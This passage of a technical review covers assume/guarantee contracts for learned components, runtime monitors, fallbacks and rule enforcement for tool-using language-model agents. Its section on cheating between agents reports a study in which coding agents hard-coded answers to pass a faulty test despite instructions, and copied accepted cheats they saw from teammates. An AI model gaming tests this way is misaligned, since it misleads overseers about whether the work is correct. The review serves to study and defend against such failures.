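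Adalat and colleagues compared 15 training methods in six simulated environments, with three runs per setting. In three environments, no set of separate shields could enforce the safety rule without contracts. In one of these, two agents hold doors open while a third walks through, and the safety rule is that the third must always have a way back. Without contracts, its shield has to keep it out of the doorways because the others might leave. If the other agents' contracts guarantee that they will stay, the shield can let it cross.

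In the environments where separate shields did work, contracts brought higher rewards, close to those of a shielded team under central control. Adalat and colleagues report the rewards only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The evidence for their automatic contract search is also limited in places, since the search considered only two candidates in the door environment.

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, consider teams whose agents have different abilities. They split a team's task into subtasks and give each one a contract with a time limit and a required success probability. Any agent that can meet the contract may take the subtask. Their algorithm assigns agents to subtasks and sets the required probabilities so that the team would meet its target with as little further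 training as possible. It then trains the agents that fall short, measures them again, and repeats the process.

In the main example, a chess knight, king and rook press plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. After 0.94 million training steps, the agent assigned to the first plate succeeded 1% of the time and the king reached the throne 55% of the time. The algorithm switched the team to another route and later reassigned several subtasks. By 2.75 million steps, every subtask on the chosen route had an estimated success rate of at least 98%.

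On three other benchmarks, with five training runs each, the trained teams completed the task in every final evaluation. The baselines (a single policy for the whole team and two existing methods, ATAD and LOTaD) varied in reliability between environments, and comparable baselines took about 7 to 11 times as long to train in a timing test. However, Klukas and Neary let only one subtask run at a time and assume that idle agents don't interfere, which removes many of the interactions that make composition difficult.

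Sometimes the agents' goals can't all be fully met. Dewes and Dimitrova (2024), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, score each agent's own goal and a shared goal between 0 and 1, and combine the scores. In their example, three vehicles serve a construction site. Each vehicle's own goal counts for one sixth of the total, and the shared goal of answering calls counts for half. If calls and bad weather never stop, the best possible total is 5/6, because either two vehicles each lose half the score for their own goal by driving in bad weather, or one vehicle loses all of it by giving up its rest periods at the base.

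The contract lists which of these divisions the team may use and attaches assumptions and guarantees to each total. Dewes and Dimitrova restrict both to safety properties and don't allow an agent to break its own assumption, so an agent can't satisfy its contract the way the parked robot did. Their method verifies agents but doesn't train them. They report that it makes verification more modular and helps it scale to larger systems.

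### When the promises hold and the goal fails

All these methods aim to ensure that the whole system works if each component does. Optimising one component can undermine this by changing another's inputs. Suppose the controller fails on 10% of estimates with an error between 0.4 and 0.5 m, and never on smaller errors. The old estimator's error was in that range 10% of the time, so the controller failed 1% of the time. The camera team then trains the estimator for a smoother ride. Overestimating the distance makes the car brake less often, so the new network tends to overestimate. Its error never exceeds 0.5 m but is now above 0.4 m in 60% of estimates, so the controller fails 6% of the time.

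The estimator still conforms and the controller is unchanged, but the controller now fails 6% of the time. A cap on how much more likely each output may become, like the density-ratio clause described earlier, would have limited the increase in failures. The controller team could also promise a success rate for the worst input that its assumption allows. Klukas and Neary define a subtask's success rate this way, as the lowest probability of success over all the states in which the subtask may begin. But they estimate it from sampled runs, so changes elsewhere in the team can still make their figures wrong.

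A different failure arises when the contract for the whole system, the parent contract, omits something people want. The components may then behave in unwanted ways without breaking any contract. In Kazemi and colleagues' traffic network, the parent contract is just the nine local contracts joined together. On a quiet street, a light could stay red for all 100 steps in front of five cars. The light would still meet its contract because its queue never exceeds 20, and the whole network might meet its contract too.

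If the system's goal omits a requirement, dividing the system into smaller parts won't reveal the omission, because every local contract is derived from that goal. Finding the missing requirement takes tests of the assembled system that aren't derived from the contracts.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also change each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code for specific test inputs and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

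In teams, agents could open a shared record of their colleagues' code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, empty record | 33% |
| In a team, only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
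| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw them cheated. The 33% cheating rate in the first round came largely from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Team agents with an empty record and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68 cases.

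In contract terms, each agent guaranteed that it would pass the tests and would not special-case them, but the automatic check covered only the first guarantee. A failure rate measured on isolated agents also depends on an unwritten assumption that their inputs contain no accepted cheats. As a rough illustration, if two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent saw the first one's accepted cheat and copied it 94% of the time, both would cheat in about 6.6% of cases.

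Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks carried an accepted label. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always carry over from one problem to the next.

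Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages won't apply to other systems. But they do show that testing agents in isolation can miss a large risk.

Warnings helped if they came early. When a cheat had no label, an honest agent's chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after such a warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

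Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that evaluators test agents while the agents can see their teammates' graded work. A contract for the team could require both, and let nothing into the shared record until it passes the hidden tests. It is not yet known whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

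## When inputs leave the assumed conditions

A plain contract permits any behaviour once its assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must serve every plane on time, on the assumption that no more than about 100 arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system could serve none of them and still meet its contract. A better system would make one plane wait, or respond to all of them a little more slowly.

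Synthesis tools can use this freedom, for example to build a smaller circuit. Similarly, if neither the training data nor the reward covers conditions outside the assumption, a learned component has not been trained to behave sensibly there, so designers have to specify that behaviour separately.

Bloem and colleagues propose two goals for it. "Don't be lazy" means that the system should keep as much of its guarantee as it can enforce, even though the assumption has failed. "Never give up" applies when the system can't enforce the guarantee against every possible environment. It should still try, because the environment may not do its worst. For instance, 101 planes may be manageable if they don't all declare an emergency at once. (Their other two goals are to meet the contract when the assumption holds, and to avoid making the assumption false, as the parked robot did.)

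### What a running system can check

Most ways of handling a failed assumption depend on noticing that it failed, and some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A light sensor can show at any moment whether it is daylight. An assumption about how another part uses the output is easier to check at start-up, by comparing the installed controller's version with the one named in the contract. If an assumption says that something will eventually happen, a monitor can detect a failure only if the contract sets a deadline.

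An assumption about a distribution takes many inputs to check. Suppose a tenth of the test images were dark, and a monitor raises an alarm if at least six of the last 20 images are dark. If the images are independent and the mix hasn't changed, the alarm is raised about 1% of the time. If half the images are now dark, it is raised about 98% of the time. The monitor usually detects this change, but only after the component has processed a batch of images under the wrong conditions.

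Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor and build one of each for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

| Monitor | What it examines | In the runway study | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Measurements from other sensors | Compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits | Any condition without a sensor |
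| Out-of-distribution | The input itself | Compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, with the training images | Strange content in an image with ordinary brightness and colour |
| Out-of-model-scope | The network's internal values or output | Checks whether values near the output resemble those from correct detections | Errors that look like correct detections inside the network |

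The operating-conditions monitor uses explicit rules, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software. The stated conditions for the runway network include clear daylight, but the data set records no weather, so the monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude. When Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to the images, the position data stayed the same, so this monitor couldn't detect the change.

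The out-of-distribution monitor rejects an image if any of its four properties is extreme compared with the training images. If the accepted range for each property leaves out 1% of ordinary images, the monitor rejects up to 4% of them. The monitor's training data must also match the contract. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images met the contract's limits on position and attitude, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the monitor would have treated images from outside the contract as normal.

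### Why unusual inputs are hard to detect

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that unusual inputs aren't always dangerous and that ordinary ones can be. For example, a network may handle an unfamiliar road well but miss a pedestrian on a familiar one. The paper recommends judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs.

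Detectors that reuse a classifier's internal features can also fail because the classifier learns only what separates its own categories. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs, which were not in the training data. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random dog picture as more unusual than a random picture from the training categories, was 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored so low because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

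They also trained a separate classifier on examples from both inside and outside, an advantage that ordinary detectors don't have. On difficult test sets, even this classifier couldn't cleanly separate the two groups using the network's features. They conclude that such detectors test for something other than what matters. Their argument is convincing for new kinds of object, but it has little bearing on a direct check of brightness, which doesn't depend on what the network learned.

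An alarm may also fail to show what is wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared detectors on several kinds of unusual image and reported that they separated these images from ordinary ones well but were much worse at telling the kinds apart. The right response depends on the kind. According to Ferreira and colleagues, a backup sensor can help when a camera is faulty. When the object belongs to none of the network's categories, the response shouldn't rely on getting a better answer.

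### How reliable the detectors are

Recent results for robot failure detectors vary widely. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested existing detectors on a robot policy and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5. A detector called STAC scored 0.62 on tasks seen in training and 0.49 on new ones. Three comparable detectors scored between 0.61 and 0.73 on the new tasks.

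STAC did far better in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), where it caught 99% of erratic failures by a robot that had to close boxes of different sizes from those in training. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, so it isn't directly comparable with the others, but detectors clearly need to be tested again for each new task.

Some detectors score well because of flaws in the test. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a robot benchmark that ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit. Successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, so counting steps predicted failure perfectly. When the researchers used only the first five steps of every run, four detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63 on AUROC, and none was clearly better than guessing. Using five steps tests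 only early detection, but a fallback usually needs an early warning. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) calls for evaluations to report the detection delay and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, in addition to AUROC.

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs violate the assumption, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 that violate the assumption and 495 of the 9,900 that satisfy it, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct.

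The monitor is still useful. Only five of the 9,410 inputs it doesn't flag are outside the assumed conditions, or about 0.05%, compared with 1% of all inputs. But if the camera takes 30 images a second, the monitor raises about one and a half false alarms every second, so the car can't brake at each one.

One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent from image to image, it would still detect 86% of violations that last three images, and its false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.01%. But whatever causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, so the improvement is likely to be smaller.

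These rates also apply only to the reference distribution. In the example, undetected violations make up 0.05% of all inputs. If they receive high proxy scores and training makes them 20 times more common, they will make up 1%, even though the monitor hasn't changed. A density-ratio cap limits this increase, but designers should also measure the monitor again after each round of training.

### Tolerating brief violations

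A system can sometimes keep its guarantee despite a few violations of its assumption. Under *k-resilience*, the guarantee holds for up to k violations between recovery periods, provided those periods are long enough.

Suppose a car keeps 2 m more than its minimum safe gap. Each bad distance estimate reduces this margin by up to 0.4 m, and each good one restores 0.1 m. The car can tolerate five bad estimates, after which it needs 20 good ones to recover fully. The controller doesn't have to know which estimates were bad, so this works without a monitor.

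Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, look for mistakes in a contract by counting how many violations of its assumptions a system can tolerate. In their example, a robot must visit a goal region whenever it receives a signal to move, and must never hit an obstacle. The contract's assumptions include that the robot moves in the direction it chooses and receives the signal only after reporting that it is ready. The goal is one cell from the obstacle, so the designers would expect the robot to tolerate one wrong movement, but the analysis found that it could tolerate five.

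The contract never required the robot to report that it was ready, so the robot could avoid the dangerous trip by staying unready. Once Ehlers and Raman required it to report ready repeatedly, the number fell to one, as expected. An unexpectedly robust contract may therefore be one that the component can meet without doing its task.

Resilience helps with isolated faults, such as a dropped image, but not with an hour of fog, which leaves no time to recover. Bloem and colleagues therefore judge that resilience only partly meets their goal "Don't be lazy".

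### Losing the guarantee gradually

A *robust* contract allows some violation of the guarantee but limits it according to the size of the assumption's violation. One way to measure both is to count the steps at which they occur. For example, suppose a controller must grant two kinds of request immediately but never both at once, and its contract assumes that they never arrive together. If they do arrive together, a plain contract lets the controller ignore every later request. A robust controller would miss one grant and then resume granting requests, so one step of violated assumption leads to one step of violated guarantee.

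Existing methods minimise this ratio for the worst case. Bloem and colleagues count this as meeting "Don't be lazy", but note that the controller may still do less than it could when the environment is less adverse than the worst case.

When an assumption bounds a measured quantity, exceeding the bound by ε might weaken the guarantee at most in proportion to ε. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed and brakes fully once the estimated distance falls below D. If the estimator errs by at most 0.5 m, the car starts braking no closer than D − 0.5 m from the obstacle. If the error can reach 0.5 m + ε, the car may start braking up to ε closer than that, so it stops at most ε closer to the obstacle.

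The argument works because a small change in the estimate causes only a small change in where the car stops. It fails if a small error triggers an entirely different command, as it can near the edge of one of the taxiing controller's bands. It also fails if the camera misses the obstacle, because ε is then not small.

In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues want to extend proportional loss to language-model agents. They propose separate contracts for whether a plan follows its instructions, whether current conditions allow it, and whether its execution is physically safe. Each contract would allow violations up to some ε.

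One of several missing pieces is an adequate way to measure how far apart two plans are in meaning. If a care robot's instructions change from "Room 15" to "Room 16", only one character differs, but the robot visits the wrong person. A rewording that changes every word may leave the plan the same. Existing methods certify robustness to small changes in the text rather than in its meaning.

For language-model agents, proportional loss of guarantee is still a research proposal. Nobody has yet proved a theorem that bounds the loss, and there are no established methods for deciding how far to relax an assumption based on observed violations, or for updating the contracts and their combined probability bounds afterwards. Even with such a theorem and methods, the system would still need a monitor for hard violations, such as leaving the approved operating conditions altogether.

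### A wider contract with a weaker promise

Designers can also give a component a second contract that covers more conditions but guarantees less. For the distance estimator, one contract might guarantee an error of at most 0.5 m in daylight, and the other an error of at most 2 m at any time of day. The component has to meet both contracts, and each needs its own evidence.

Relying only on the weaker guarantee may slow the car only slightly. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s. To allow for 1.5 m of extra error, it has to stop in 17.25 m, which limits its speed to about 14.4 m/s. The controller could keep to that speed all the time and need no monitor. If it speeds up in daylight, it relies on the monitor again, and if the monitor misses a violation, the car will be driving too fast for the accuracy of its estimates.

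If a component can influence its conditions and is rewarded equally in training for meeting either guarantee, it has an incentive to move into conditions where only the easier guarantee applies. This is a milder version of making its own assumption false.

Miao and colleagues tested an inverse perception contract in simulated driving. Two networks estimated a car's position in its lane and its distance to the car ahead. Another network, trained as the contract, gave a set of possible true states for each estimate, and the controller acted on the riskiest state in the set. In fog the sets should grow, which makes the car more cautious without a separate alarm.

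This approach provably keeps the car safe if the set of possible states always contains the true one and any action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. The experiments covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the networks' raw estimates, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather, and it left its lane or hit the car ahead in the other 45.

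The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe and kept the original nine safe. On average, the corrected car took 2.8% longer to finish the 33 scenarios than it would have with perfect perception, so it didn't achieve safety by simply stopping.

In the other 12 scenarios, Miao and colleagues found that the true state had fallen outside the set, so the proof no longer applied. Across their test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The outcome also depended heavily on how the car steered:

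| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (modified) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (modified) | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic | 15 | 15 |

All three used the same perception networks and correction. The conformance rate was 91.2%, so the successful runs probably contained misses too, and whether a miss led to an accident may have depended on the controller. The sets are also learned from data, so they could be too small in weather unlike any in the training data, just when the car needs them most. Designers still need a plan for conditions that even the wider contract doesn't cover.

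### Fallbacks and people

A fallback is a simpler behaviour, such as braking to a stop, that the system switches to when it can no longer rely on the learned component. It needs its own contract, whose assumption has to hold at the moment of the switch. If a car travels at 30 m/s, needs one second to detect a problem and switch, and then brakes at 6 m/s², it covers 30 m before braking and 75 m while braking. Detection therefore has to start at least 105 m before the hazard. The fallback also has to work without whatever has just failed, unlike the backup unit on Ariane 5, which ran the same software as the primary unit.

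Fallbacks can also be too cautious. The taxiing monitor kept the aircraft safe by stopping it after about 15 images. Bensalem and colleagues suggest intermediate steps, such as lowering speed, permitting fewer actions, or shortening the time an agent may act before checking in. In their example, a care robot may use a poorly lit corridor at reduced speed but may not enter a room during a clinical procedure.

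The system can also refuse the task or hand it to a person. If getting the driver's attention takes eight seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 240 m before any braking begins. And if only 16% of alarms are real, the driver may soon stop taking them seriously.

Bloem and colleagues describe a controller designed to reduce both problems. It calculates in advance how the environment could force a failure, then monitors whether events are following that course. It requests help only if they are, and only while a minimum number of steps remains before the danger. This fits "Never give up", because the controller keeps working as long as the environment isn't behaving in the worst possible way. But it requires a model of the environment that is good enough to predict failures, and such a model is often unavailable for a component that works from images.

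The system still has to act while it waits for the person. Bloem and colleagues discuss one rule under which the system uses a strategy that guarantees success wherever one exists, and elsewhere uses one that would succeed if the environment cooperated.

The two goals separate the responses as follows:

| Response | Don't be lazy | Never give up |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate up to k violations | Yes, up to k | No |
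| Proportional loss | Yes, if designers can measure the violation | No |
| Wider contract, weaker promise | Yes, within the wider assumption | No |
| Fallback | In part, since it keeps safety but usually abandons the task | No |
| Referral to a person | No | Yes, if the person has time to act |

A system will usually need several of these responses. A car might keep driving normally through a few bad images, slow down if they continue, and pull over if it can no longer rely on even the wider contract.

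### Rewriting the contract after a violation

An assumption that has failed once may fail again, so engineers may want to change the contract itself. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a method that automates this for synthesised controllers. Given a contract and a record of a violation, the method looks for a new contract that allows the observed behaviour, that some controller can still satisfy, and that gives up as little of the original as possible.

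Their main example is an arbiter that shares a communication channel, or bus, between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and never grant access while the bus is locked. The contract assumes that the bus is never locked, and then one day it is. There are at least three ways to change the contract:

- *Drop the assumption, along with the ban on granting access while the bus is locked.* An earlier repair method did this, and the resulting arbiter ignores the lock.
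- *Assume that the bus is unlocked whenever a device has access.* This keeps every guarantee. But the assumption now mentions the arbiter's own outputs, which may let the arbiter make it false.
- *Assume that the bus always unlocks eventually.* This also keeps every guarantee, since the arbiter can wait. In practice it would need a deadline, so that a monitor could check it.

In all five case studies, which also included a lift, a mine pump and two traffic systems, the method found a contract that kept all the original guarantees. A simpler method that only deleted clauses lost guarantees in three of the five. The original assumptions were evidently stronger than necessary, so the result may not carry over to contracts whose assumptions are already as weak as possible.

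When two new contracts keep the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with the stronger assumption. They argue that weakening assumptions too far can cause unnecessary losses in later adaptations. Under the refinement rule, a buyer would prefer the contract with the weaker assumption. That choice seems better once the contract is final, but the stronger assumption makes more sense if engineers expect to revise the contract repeatedly.

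The search is slow, and for the mine pump it went through more than 4,500 candidate contracts. Georgescu and colleagues therefore say that engineers can't yet use it while a system is running, so they have to predict likely violations and prepare the new contracts in advance. A learned component takes more work, because no tool can simply build a new controller from the new contract. The team has to test the existing network against the contract, or retrain it and then test it.

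### Waymo's freeway suspension

Operators also narrow a system's operating conditions after failures, whether or not anyone has written those conditions as a contract. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. At the launch, one of its engineering directors said that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Those situations later caused trouble.

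In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Its recall report described more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The company kept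 its city rides and continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The ban covers far more than the situations in which the cars failed. Waymo could in principle have kept using freeways without construction zones, but the cars would have had to recognise construction zones reliably, which they had failed to do. A map shows whether a route uses a freeway before the ride starts. The ban therefore rules out many trips that would have gone well, but its condition is easy to enforce.

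Waymo also points out that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure averages over all its driverless miles, most of which involve no construction zone, so even if it is accurate, we can learn little from it about how the cars behave in construction zones.

The state will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections for the same problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so another software update is weak evidence on its own. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car enters a closed zone in fewer than 1% of encounters. Miles on open freeway don't count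 towards the 300, nor do encounters in which the human driver took over before it was clear what the car would do.

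## Contracts for language-model components that use tools

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because a map shows where the freeways are, but a language model's operating conditions have no such boundary. A customer-service agent (a language model that can call tools such as a refund system) may receive anything a person can type, plus any text its tools return. Designers can limit a message's length or language, but two messages within the same limits may differ greatly in how likely the model is to misread them. DaRePC narrowed the landing contract by excluding ranges of light and sun angle, but text has no comparable scale for specifying what to exclude.

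The guarantee is also harder to write. For example, a shop wants its agent to treat customers fairly and explain its decisions honestly, but no formula defines either. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts that accept a class of outcomes instead of one correct answer. For a refund request, the class might include paying, declining with a reason, and passing the case to a person. Such contracts suit open-ended work, but someone still has to decide whether a reply belongs to the class.

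Tool calls are much easier to specify. A call names a tool and puts its arguments in fixed fields, so ordinary code can read it. Designers can therefore write exact rules such as these:

| Kind of rule | Example | What the checker reads |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No refund before approval | The sequence of calls |
| Permission | Only a manager's session may change a price | The caller's permissions |
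| Budget | At most two transfers per session | A running count |
| Required check | A confirmation follows every refund | Later calls |

### A refund under contract

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, a system that enforces such rules while an agent works or checks recorded runs against them afterwards. Each contract is a pair of temporal-logic formulas, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee, that describe the *trace*, the ordered list of the agent's actions. The formulas combine yes-or-no tests with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A test might check whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an argument exceeds a limit. The assumption may use only tests of things the environment determines, such as tool results and permissions. The checking doesn't use a model, so the same trace always gets the same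 verdict.

The paper's refund example has this guarantee, with U for "until" and □ for "always":

(¬refund U approval) ∧ □(refund → amount ≤ $42)

The first half requires an approval to happen at some point and forbids refunds before it. The second half limits every refund to $42. The paper's example assumes nothing about the environment, but suppose we add the assumption that every authorisation from the policy service is valid. After each event, the contract has one of three verdicts:

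- **ACTIVE:** neither the assumption nor the guarantee has failed for good.
- **FAIL:** the guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption hasn't.
- **IDLE:** the assumption has failed for good, so the guarantee no longer applies.

"For good" means that nothing later in the session could repair the failure. A contract that requires a confirmation after each refund stays ACTIVE while a confirmation is outstanding, and becomes FAIL only if the session ends without it.

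A session might go like this:

| Step | Event | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the order | ACTIVE | The call runs |
| 2 | The agent proposes a $42 refund | FAIL | ContrAgent blocks it and tells the agent to get approval first |
| 3 | The agent asks the policy service, which approves up to $42 | ACTIVE | The call runs |
| 4 | The agent proposes a $50 refund | FAIL | ContrAgent blocks it |
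| 5 | The agent proposes a $42 refund | ACTIVE | The customer gets the money |

ContrAgent checks each call before the tool runs. It removes a blocked call from the trace, so the contract returns to ACTIVE and the agent can try again.

If the policy service returns an expired authorisation at step 3, the verdict is IDLE. Under a plain implication, the agent could then refund any amount without violating the contract. ContrAgent instead intervenes whenever a contract leaves ACTIVE, and it can withhold the faulty reply from the agent. The verdict also shows engineers that they should check the policy service rather than the agent.

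This contract still has two loopholes. First, the limit applies to each call, so the agent could send two refunds of $42 unless the designers also cap the number of refunds. Second, if the assumption failed at any point in a recorded run, the final verdict is IDLE, even if the agent had already broken its guarantee. An agent that overpays and later provokes an invalid reply from the policy service would therefore receive IDLE instead of FAIL. This hardly matters while a monitor blocks the first overpayment, but it would if a team trained an agent on the final verdicts, and the paper lists turning contracts into training rewards as future work.

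### How well the rules worked

The main live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents have to follow written procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each area:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
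| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The second model matched ContrAgent on forbidden tasks only by blocking most of the permitted ones too. Prompting worked less well as the procedures grew. With ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, compared with 100% under ContrAgent. With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Under ContrAgent, the weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks (68%) because a monitor only blocks bad calls, and the model still has to produce the right ones.

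These results are strong evidence that the contracts enforce known rules, but weaker evidence that the rules are complete. In a replay of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught only about 75%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 55% of 95 runs. Correcting the most influential yes-or-no test raised the overall figure by 0.3 percentage points, so the paper attributes the misses to rules that the contracts lacked. This does not explain why the contracts did much better in the live test.

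Violation counts also need careful reading, because a simple count gives a procedural lapse the same weight as an unauthorised payment. On another benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 60% of retail tasks, 36% of airline tasks and 25% of telecom tasks, but it did not complete any task four times without breaking a rule. This result was due almost entirely to one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 got both the outcome and the procedure right in all four attempts on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks, respectively.

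### Tolerating lapses

Blocking the first violation makes sense for payments but would be excessive for a slightly curt reply. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates hard constraints, which must hold at every step, from soft ones, which the agent may break briefly if it recovers. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract over a session of fixed length if two statements hold, given that the session's preconditions were met:

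- With probability at least p, no hard constraint fails at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever more than a share δ of the soft constraints fail at one step, the share is back to δ or less within k steps.

Here p is the required probability, δ is the tolerated share of failing soft constraints, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. Suppose there are ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If two constraints fail at step 5, the number failing must drop to one or zero at some step no later than step 8. A single failing constraint never counts as a lapse, so if politeness is one of the ten, an agent could be rude in every message and still meet the soft guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues caution against reading the guarantee as requiring soft compliance to stay at or above 1 − δ at every step. It may fall below that level if it recovers within k steps.

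Recovery does not help an agent satisfy the hard constraints, so small risks at each step add up over a session, as they did over a long taxi. If violations are independent across steps, an agent can satisfy these constraints over 100 steps with probability p = 0.99 only if it violates them in at most about one step in 10,000.

Bhardwaj tested seven models on financial advice, with 30 six-turn sessions under contract and 30 without for each model. Under contract, the model had the rules in its prompt and one chance to correct a reply that broke a soft constraint. GPT-4o-mini judged every turn against 12 constraints. These are averages over the seven models:

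| | With contract | Without contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints satisfied | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Soft constraints satisfied | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Soft violations per session | 6.15 | 0.10 |

The agents under contract scored far worse on soft constraints. Bhardwaj argues that the contract merely revealed violations that would otherwise go unseen. This doesn't fit the design, because the same evaluator also scored the sessions without a contract and found almost no soft violations. Either the agents broke more soft constraints under contract, or the scoring differed between the two conditions.

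In a follow-up test, removing the recovery mechanism left the average number of soft violations unchanged to two decimal places for all four models. Bhardwaj describes independent sessions with randomly varying replies, so the averages would normally differ at least slightly. This is a further reason to treat the violation rates as weak evidence of how contracts affect an agent's behaviour.

They don't estimate p either, because the 97.3% is the average share of hard constraints satisfied, whereas p concerns sessions with no hard violations. Under contract, Mistral Large 3 satisfied 88.2% of its hard constraints but still averaged 4.23 hard violations per session.

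The reported overhead is under 10 milliseconds per action, excluding network calls to the model's provider. Bhardwaj's checker reads precomputed values, such as a tone score, so a system that gets those values from a judge model also has to wait for that model.

### Budgets

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe two agents that asked each other for clarification in a loop for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. No text analysis is needed to prevent this, only a count. Their budget rule is

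cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ

for every resource i, where cᵢ(t) is the amount used by time t and bᵢ is the budget. Resources include money, time, tool calls and tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out may not add up to more than its own.

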